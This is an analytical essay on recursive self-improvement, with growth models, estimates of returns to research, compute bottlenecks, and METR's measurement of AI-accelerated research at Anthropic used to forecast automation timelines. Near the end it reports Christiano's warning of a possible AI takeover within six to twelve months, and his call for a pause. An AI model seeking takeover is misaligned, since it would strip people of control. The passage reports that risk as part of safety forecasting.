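Most extrapolations of past trends assume that people will keep doing most AI research. With recursive self-improvement, progress could follow a different kind of curve. In 1965, I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

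Good's conclusion does not follow from his premises alone. Suppose the first machine's successor is one unit better, the next is half a unit better than that, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine designs a better one forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good on similar grounds in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that there may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or if the loop runs short of something intelligence cannot supply. Whether Good was right therefore depends on how large each gain is and how quickly it comes.

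### Where the exponent comes from

Economists usually describe the loop with one equation for A, a measure of how capable AI is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much faster progress gets as AI improves. If r is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time stays the same. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

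Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces r back to a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 62% if λ is 0.7. The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers is fixed, the percentage growth rate halves each time A doubles. In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

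AI changes this because better software provides more researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A measure how efficiently it uses computing power. Doubling A then lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L equals C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation and treating C as fixed gives the first equation, with

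r = 1 + λ − β

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β.

In this version of the model, the number of AI researchers grows, but they don't get smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and considers it something of a lower bound, because a company could also use its AI researchers to make AI more intelligent.

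A similar loop has operated before. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found that, over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to an r of 2. A larger population produced more ideas, and the resulting technology fed more people. The equation implies that the population would eventually become infinite, but the loop weakened long before that, and population growth has slowed since the 1960s.

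### What a small difference in r does

Let A start at 1 and k be 1 per year. The table compares three values of r.

| r | A after 1 year | A after 3 years | A after 8 years | Years to reach 1,000 | Years to reach 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.59 | 13.8 | 357 | 10.0 | 29.8 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 20.1 | 2,981 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.1 | 2.87 | 35.4 | 9.8 million | 5.0 | 7.5 |

With an r of 1.1, A becomes infinite at year ten. With the other two values, it never does.

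Early data cannot settle which kind of growth is under way. After one year, the results for neighbouring values of r differ by only about 5%. A forecaster who measures 2.87 could conclude that r is 1.1, or that r is 1 and k is 5% higher than she thought. Even after three years, the highest result is only 2.6 times the lowest, while METR's interval for the time horizon of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, spanned a factor of 12.

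How capable AI will be on a given date is much more uncertain than when it will reach a given level. After eight years, the highest value of A is about 27,000 times the lowest, but the time A takes to reach 1,000 ranges only from five years to ten. A forecaster who does not know r can still give a useful range of dates for a milestone soon after automation, though the range widens for more distant milestones.

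Hardly anyone thinks the real A would become infinite. Physical limits, or limits on what intelligence can do, would stop the growth first. The equation must therefore fail before the date at which it makes A infinite, but it does not show how much earlier.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if AI became slightly better at research every instant. In practice, a company designs, trains and tests a model before using it to help develop the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and finds that it determines whether growth can approach infinity by a fixed date. On a graph, such growth approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

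Superexponential growth need not have an asymptote, even in a continuous model. If A grows at a rate of A × log A, its percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A stays finite. Starting from 2, A reaches 6.6 after one year, about 1.1 million after three, and a 45-digit number after five. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. Only a narrow set of equations behaves this way, so Ord would have treated it as a footnote if he had not gone on to consider discrete steps.

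If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from 1 with time in years, it becomes infinite after one year. If each turn of the loop instead takes a year and adds A² at the end, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the following years. A still grows extremely fast, but it stays finite because only a finite number of turns fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

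Ord's theorem states that growth has a vertical asymptote, meaning it reaches infinity in a finite time, if and only if the generation times sum to a finite total and the gains from all the generations sum to infinity. Infinitely many generations must therefore fit into a finite time, so even enormous gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

His example comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. Suppose the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs doing the research then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to four years, and the speed doubles every time, so both conditions hold and the speed becomes infinite after four years.

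Suppose instead that a factory always needs at least three months to turn a new design into working chips. The first four doublings take three years and nine months, as before, but each later doubling takes three months. After four years, computers are 32 times faster than at the start, and growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, with speed increasing 16-fold a year.

Ord considers it plausible that AI progress as a whole could follow roughly this pattern. It would be exponential while people do the research, accelerate as AI shortens the improvement loop, settle into a faster exponential once the loop cannot get shorter, and finally level off. Some loops are already very short. An AI needs only seconds to rewrite the software that manages its work, but repeating this with the same underlying model probably yields little after a while. Redesigning the main stage of training takes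 months, and replacing today's most advanced chipmaking machines would take decades.

The main evidence for a floor on the length of each improvement cycle is that long training runs at the leading companies can take three months or more. This figure comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies may be able to avoid some of that wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

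A floor on the generation time narrows a forecast's range at the early end. It rules out the inference that unlimited AI must follow within a fixed number of months once doublings start to shrink, as in the *AI 2027* model. Growth could still be fast. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, companies would make a decade of progress every year.

He also warns against inferring an asymptote from accelerating data. If A grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, those figures would fit a curve that stays finite forever, even though many people would expect A to become infinite soon. Without strong assumptions about the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion, because growth can later speed up or slow down.

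The choice of measure can also mislead. Progress in chess programs looks like a straight line on the usual rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Taking a logarithm doesn't remove a vertical asymptote, because the logarithm of a number that grows without limit also grows without limit. But METR's time horizon could become infinite without AI becoming infinitely capable, if the AI simply stopped failing at tasks like those in METR's collection.

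### The returns to software research

The value of r is above 1 exactly when the ratio λ/β is above 1. Economists usually report this ratio and call it the returns to research. If efficiency and research effort have both grown steadily, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the returns to software research could be high enough for progress to accelerate after full automation. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated these returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21) include values below 1.

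Chan and colleagues used the central estimates, which average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields, to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. At these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Starting from an estimate that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, they found that progress would become ten times faster than today in about 17 months if nothing else slowed it.

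The next table repeats the calculation for other returns, taking β as 1. The clock starts when AI fully automates the research.

| Returns (λ/β) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% longer | Never | 136 months |
| 1.0 | The same | Never | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 31 months | 26 months |
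| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 9 months | 10 months |

All of these returns fall inside at least one published interval, but the time they imply for a thousandfold improvement ranges from ten months to more than 11 years. This uncertainty widens a forecast toward both earlier and later dates.

The average λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, even though λ is supposed to account for duplicated effort. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, and some of the effect attributed to researchers may have come from that growth. If λ is really 1 and the ratio is still about 1.39, β must be 0.72, and progress takes 23 months instead of 17 to become ten times faster. If the growth in computing power also inflated the ratio, progress may not accelerate at all.

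Other flaws could make the estimates too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out work in neighbouring fields that also helped. Most estimates may be too low because they ignore improvements made after a model's main training. They may also be too low if smarter researchers are worth more than extra ones, since many mediocre scientists may never do what one brilliant scientist can. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

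Cunningham and colleagues used a different method and got returns of about 1, which is the threshold. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, including computing power, were both tripling every year. They also list an estimate that efficiency is improving tenfold a year. Using that figure would raise the returns to 2.1.

The choice affects their conclusion about the present, when people still do much of the work. They calculate that progress can accelerate without more staff or chips only if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, raises research effort by at least 15%. (Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7.) They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, based on a fourfold uplift that Anthropic's engineers reported. With returns of 2.1, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. This does not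 show that acceleration has begun, because the fourfold figure is very likely too high and research effort has probably been growing faster than they assumed. The errors in these inputs are larger than the margin between the estimated gain and the threshold.

Even with returns below 1, full automation could produce a large one-off speed-up before diminishing returns set in. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate this initial speed-up at between two and 32 times, with a median of eight. If progress starts eight times faster and returns are only 0.7, software still improves a thousandfold in about 17 months, before the pace falls back to today's. The same improvement would take about as long with returns of 1.4 and no initial speed-up. In forecasts of the first year or two after automation, the size of the initial speed-up therefore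 matters as much as whether returns are above or below 1.

Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029, and superforecasters gave a median of 8%. These estimates are for different questions and can both be right, because the METR forecasts also depend on whether automation arrives in time.

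### Whether scarce computing power holds AI researchers back

AI companies could run millions of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI uses about half a million tokens on a research task that takes a person a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, or between two million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way. These figures hold only if AI able to match expert researchers costs no more to run than today's AI.

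But these researchers would also need computing power for experiments. If a company gets a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might be stuck waiting for results. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that the simple growth equation overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments as well as thinking.

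How much this matters depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers and computing power are substitutes, so careful thinking can make up for having fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of experiments limits what any number of researchers can achieve. For example, if the two inputs have equal weight and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while computing power stays the same, effective research effort rises about 330-fold with a σ of 2.58. With a σ of 0.5, it nearly doubles, and no number of additional researchers could raise it beyond double.

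In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of four AI companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using far more of it per researcher, they are treating the two as substitutes. The data consist of 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

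They fitted two versions of the model, and the results contradict each other.

| Version | What researchers need | Estimated σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Computing power | 2.58 | Strong substitutes |
| Frontier experiments | Experiments close to the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Almost perfect complements |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero. The versions give different estimates because the largest models have grown so quickly. Each unit of computing power has become cheaper, but the price of an experiment near the size of the largest model has risen faster than wages.

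Under the baseline result, an explosion is possible if λ is larger than β, as in the simple equation. Under the other result, an explosion is possible only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible because, if it were true, human researchers could have caused an explosion by themselves. Whether an explosion is plausible therefore depends largely on which result is correct.

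The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. If the baseline were correct, accounting for the size of each company's training runs should not have changed σ, but σ changed completely. The frontier estimate has a worse data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI has since estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. The gap between this ratio and the assumed one-third is far too large to ignore, although some of it may come from differences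 in what each source counts as training.

Other research also supports the case for a bottleneck. It has found that many algorithmic improvements, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. A small experiment can miss such an improvement, and a company that stopped adding chips might find that its best new ideas no longer improved its models. More efficient software doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

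On the other hand, researchers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and AI might learn to do this better. It might also find improvements that need few experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that companies may have found ideas that suit large models because they expected to build ever larger ones. With a fixed supply of chips, companies would have more reason to look for ideas that suit small models, as many university laboratories do now.

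The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips. This loop could also accelerate progress, but more slowly than one that needs only software, because chip factories take years to build.

A forecaster who takes both results seriously ends up with two separate groups of dates for what follows automation. Large gains may come within months if extra researchers can substitute for experiments. Otherwise, progress will depend mostly on the growth of computing power, which is slower but easier to predict. Better data on how companies divide their computing power could greatly narrow the forecast, as could an experiment that gave some research teams extra staff and others extra chips. Most of the other unknowns here would take longer to resolve.

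### Writing code or choosing what to work on

The equation with r assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, their part limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose programming takes half of the time on a project and AI does it 100 times faster. The project then takes 50.5% as long as before, so research is only about twice as fast, and making the AI another 100 times faster would barely help. The limit is a tenfold speed-up if AI can do 90% of the work and a hundredfold speed-up if it can do 99%, so the last few tasks that AI learns raise the limit most.

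The hard part of AI research may be deciding which experiments to run, noticing that a whole approach is mistaken and inventing new designs, rather than programming. Researchers often call this ability "taste". Cunningham and colleagues include it among the possible bottlenecks, and show how such a bottleneck could produce a misleading spurt of growth. If training a model has two necessary stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them, overall efficiency rises quickly while AI makes that stage cheaper. But even if that stage became free, the total cost would only halve. A forecaster who measured growth during the spurt might conclude that r was above 1, even though progress was about to stall.

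METR found something similar on a small scale in a July 2026 experiment. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly, and each further 1% of speed cost an estimated $2,500. The agents seem to have run out of ideas after finding the easy improvements.

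AI's research judgement also appears to be improving. Anthropic compared how well its models and human researchers decide what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models made the better choice 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In some settings, AI also predicts more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. However, these results involve steps that researchers can test fairly soon, so they are weaker evidence about whether AI could propose an approach whose value takes years to establish.

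AI might not need much research taste if progress comes mainly from trying many small changes and keeping whatever works. Millions of AI researchers could do that very well, as long as they had enough computing power. Poor taste wastes experiments, so a company with few chips needs better taste than one with many. Chan and colleagues report a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate, but they know of no data on which tasks those will be.

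If choosing research directions is the bottleneck, an intelligence explosion could come years after AI can replace a company's programmers. This possibility moves the late end of a forecast later, particularly if the forecast uses METR's software tasks to date the start of the explosion. It hardly changes the early end, because AI may acquire research judgement at about the same time as programming skill, or may succeed without that judgement.

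An explosion could also be confined to the abilities that AI research requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that affect the economy. Computers can check answers in programming and mathematics, but in fields such as biology AI may have to wait for slow and costly experiments. Training data may also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Software efficiency could then rise a thousandfold while AI's ability to run a company or develop a drug improved much less. Forecasters who define transformative AI by its effects on the world, as Ord does, should therefore allow for a longer and less certain delay after the explosion than those forecasting the automation of AI research.

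## What measurements of AI-assisted AI research show so far

Until late 2026, forecasters had to estimate the strength of the feedback loop in AI-assisted research from staff surveys, measures of code output and old data on human researchers. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gave them a direct measurement of how fast one leading company's models are improving and a guess at how much of that speed comes from AI.

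### What METR did at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to the work, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about fifteen interviews with staff and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic shared data on each stage of training and the computing power used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and its forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Lorica notes that METR did not get unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

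The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Most of its tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR puts the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, but says that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

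The looser range is better to use because the statistical interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis. Other reasonable methods gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case part of the acceleration is probably not real, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

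The unreleased models also matter to the result. Mowshowitz writes that with only the public models, a reader could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Forum user dprkay (2026) tested this idea in *dprkay's Shortform* by redrawing METR's graph. A jump at Mythos fitted the data quite well, but only if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times the earlier one. The jump therefore explains some of the acceleration but leaves much of it unexplained.

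METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Outsiders can debate the 1.9 figure, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust because Anthropic withheld the evidence behind it. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that even its own researchers and Anthropic's, who could see the redacted material, were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

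Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises this as capabilities improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reads the report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. That is a fair reading of the central estimate, but Anthropic would not have reached the threshold if the true speedup were 1.3 or 1.5.

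Anthropic had been more cautious in public. Its August risk report said that AI had sped up research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The agreement suggests that METR's arithmetic is sound, but it is weak corroboration because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data.

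### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of their quality.

Even if every line were as good as before, research would not go eight times faster. Researchers also read, think, design experiments and talk to one another. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much more a researcher gets done overall, which he calls researcher uplift. (His colleagues did not all agree with his assumptions.) He began with a standard model from economics:

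U = M^β

Here U is the uplift, M is the factor by which code output has risen, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent on code before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is 2.83. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the middle answer among the people he asked, and he is unsure of it. If β is 0.3 instead, U is 1.9, and if β is 0.7, U is 4.3.

The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. More code might be nearly useless without more thinking, or it might replace a lot of thinking, for instance if researchers try every idea. Kwa varied this assumption using the elasticity of substitution, which economists also apply to researchers and computing power.

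| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (substitutes) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift is nearly the same whether code is of little use by itself or can replace other work. If code is of little use by itself, researchers move their time to other work, and they can still produce eight times as much code only if AI has made each hour of coding 23 times as productive, which frees a lot of time. If code can replace other work, researchers spend most of the day on it, so a much smaller speed-up per hour explains the same output. The two effects nearly cancel only because the observed increase happens to be close to 7.4, the number at which they cancel exactly.

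Kwa's other checks mostly lowered the estimate. AI probably speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most, and allowing for this gave an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code. In a METR trial from early 2025, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. Adjusting for the middle estimate reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

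On the other hand, he assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times faster, his basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. He settled on about 2.5.

#### Asking the researchers

Staff give higher figures. In a March survey, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI had raised their output fourfold, and Cotra cites informal reports of about twelvefold by November. But people are poor judges of this. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with the tools. Anthropic's staff now have more, but nobody has shown that practice makes people's estimates accurate.

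Surveys can also mislead by understating what AI can do. Anthropic used a survey in its February risk report to argue that its model was far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but for other reasons.

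The obvious remedy is another randomised trial in which some developers work without AI. METR has found this hard to arrange because, by 2026, developers strongly preferred to use AI. Recruiting people for the comparison group becomes harder as AI's effect grows.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

When a company's researchers get 2.5 times as much done, its models improve less than 2.5 times as fast, because the researchers still have to share the same chips for experiments. Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate to the size of the uplift. A model's capability depends on training compute and software efficiency. Suppose software normally supplies half of the growth in capability and compute the other half. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve two and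 a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about METR's estimate.

Improving software takes both researchers and experiments. If they matter equally, the required uplift is the square of the speed-up in software, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires an uplift of four to nine. She then raises this to about ten, because a company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones sooner and needs a growing uplift just to hold the new pace.

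Other forecasters have put the requirement lower. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule that, if computing power grows as usual, progress speeds up by the uplift raised to the power 0.55, so doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of five and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eight. The table extends each estimate to other values by assuming that progress always rises as a fixed power of uplift. This is a simplification, particularly for Cotra's estimate, which depends on how long the acceleration has lasted.

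| Source of the estimate | Uplift that doubles progress | Uplift that makes progress 1.7 times as fast | Progress with an uplift of 2.5 | Progress with an uplift of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's rule, used by Kwa | 3.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 times as fast | 3.9 times as fast |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 3.4 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 | 4.9 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| Cotra | 10 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

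Cotra thinks a tenfold uplift agrees well with the twelvefold gain that staff report, and on her numbers it does. Under Greenblatt's rule, a twelvefold uplift would have made progress almost four times as fast, which is well outside METR's range, so either the staff exaggerate or the rule overstates how much researchers contribute to progress. Kwa's July figure fits METR's November estimate under Greenblatt's rule but looks too low under the others. Part of the difference may reflect real growth, because code output at Anthropic rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and eight times in the spring.

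Forecasters therefore cannot predict progress from a measured uplift until they know which row is right. Measuring both at the same company over time would help by showing how much progress a given rise in uplift produces.

### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

In August, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that their timelines had barely changed. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human ones. In November, five days after METR's report, the group published new forecasts. All of them now expected this milestone in 2027, provided that companies do not deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. In March, Kokotajlo's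 median for a very similar milestone had been 2030.

They started by separating AI's contribution from everything else. METR's twofold speed-up covers all causes, and AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. Causes of growth usually multiply, so a natural way to take 80% of a doubling is

2^0.8 = 1.74

Taking 80% of the extra speed gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.8, while Lifland and colleagues use 1.7. Applying the first method to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.6. This range doesn't account for uncertainty about the 80% figure.

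Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much (1.7 times or more) in November 2026. The group calculates that a speedup of 1.7 times is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although most other events have been running slightly behind that scenario.

When something happens that a model gave a very low probability, a forecaster can doubt the observation, doubt the model, or accept both and conclude that the world is on one of the model's rare paths. A forecaster who fully accepted the model's 4% probability of a speed-up of 1.7 or more would need evidence 24 times as likely under such a speed-up as under a smaller one to reach even odds. METR's public estimate is too imprecise to provide that evidence, since a true speed-up of 1.4 could easily have produced the same estimate.

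But nobody should have believed the 4% so firmly. Suppose a forecaster trusted the August model at 80%, and thought that if it was wrong there was a 20% chance of a speed-up this large. Once she accepts that the speed-up is real, her trust in the model should fall to

(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.44

or 44%. The surprise counts against the model as well as in favour of early dates.

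Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusions, and they kept using it. One of their methods runs the model many times, keeps only the simulated histories in which the AI-driven speed-up in November matches METR's, and takes the forecast from those. This gives a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. That is the earliest of their dates and probably the least reliable, because it relies on unusual runs of a model that has just made a large error. Requiring the histories to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May as well gives later dates, because those that match November alone typically have AI's contribution growing faster than that.

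Their other methods are simpler.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing gain in research speed from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
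| Extending Anthropic's graph of how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| A simple model of the feedback loop by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Some rows have two dates because the result depends on an assumption. The dates for research judgement differ in whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's numbers. For the capabilities index, the later date follows if the uplift that staff have reported over time is accurate, and the earlier one follows if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. In Davidson's model, superintelligence arrives in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

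In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd also extended Anthropic's automation graph and got much the same result. In his extrapolation, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

### Six methods and one company

Six methods all give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but because they draw on overlapping evidence, their agreement is weaker confirmation than six independent estimates would be. Suppose each method's date has two independent errors, one shared by all the methods and one of its own, each with a standard deviation of six months. A single method is then typically off by about eight and a half months. Averaging reduces only the errors that the methods don't share, so the average of six would still be off by about six and a half months, and the average of a thousand by about six.

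The calculations could share a large error, because most of the measurements come from Anthropic and several of the calculations use the same acceleration that METR found. If the true ratio is 1.4, the ratio METR found when it included other developers' models, the dates from those calculations all move later.

The two methods that depend least on METR's estimate use reported uplift and the automation graph, and they give mid-2028 and late 2027 respectively. Both dates are later than the July or September date for research judgement, even though staff probably exaggerate the uplift they report. The automation graph and the staff reports describe the same company, and probably many of the same people.

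The agreement shows that the conclusion does not depend on one elaborate model, which matters after the August model's failure. A forecaster can reasonably worry less about having chosen the wrong equation. She should not narrow the range much further than that, because the data could be wrong, Anthropic could be unusual, and the trends could bend before they reach the milestone. Three of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could also be too late.

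Other people who took the report seriously drew weaker conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 as under 50%, "but not so far under", and says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people overreacted because they had ignored earlier signs. By his account, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, but Anthropic had estimated its own at 1.5 or more in September, so anyone who already believed Anthropic's figure learned much less in November.

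Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is more alarmed. According to Mowshowitz's summary of a November interview, Christiano thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, with a potential takeover within six to twelve months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. Forbes Australia quoted him at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The two statements are compatible, since the first is about how soon a takeover could happen and the second is about how likely it is over a longer period. Neither gives a date for the automation of research or a probability that anyone could score.

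### Explanations that do not need a loop

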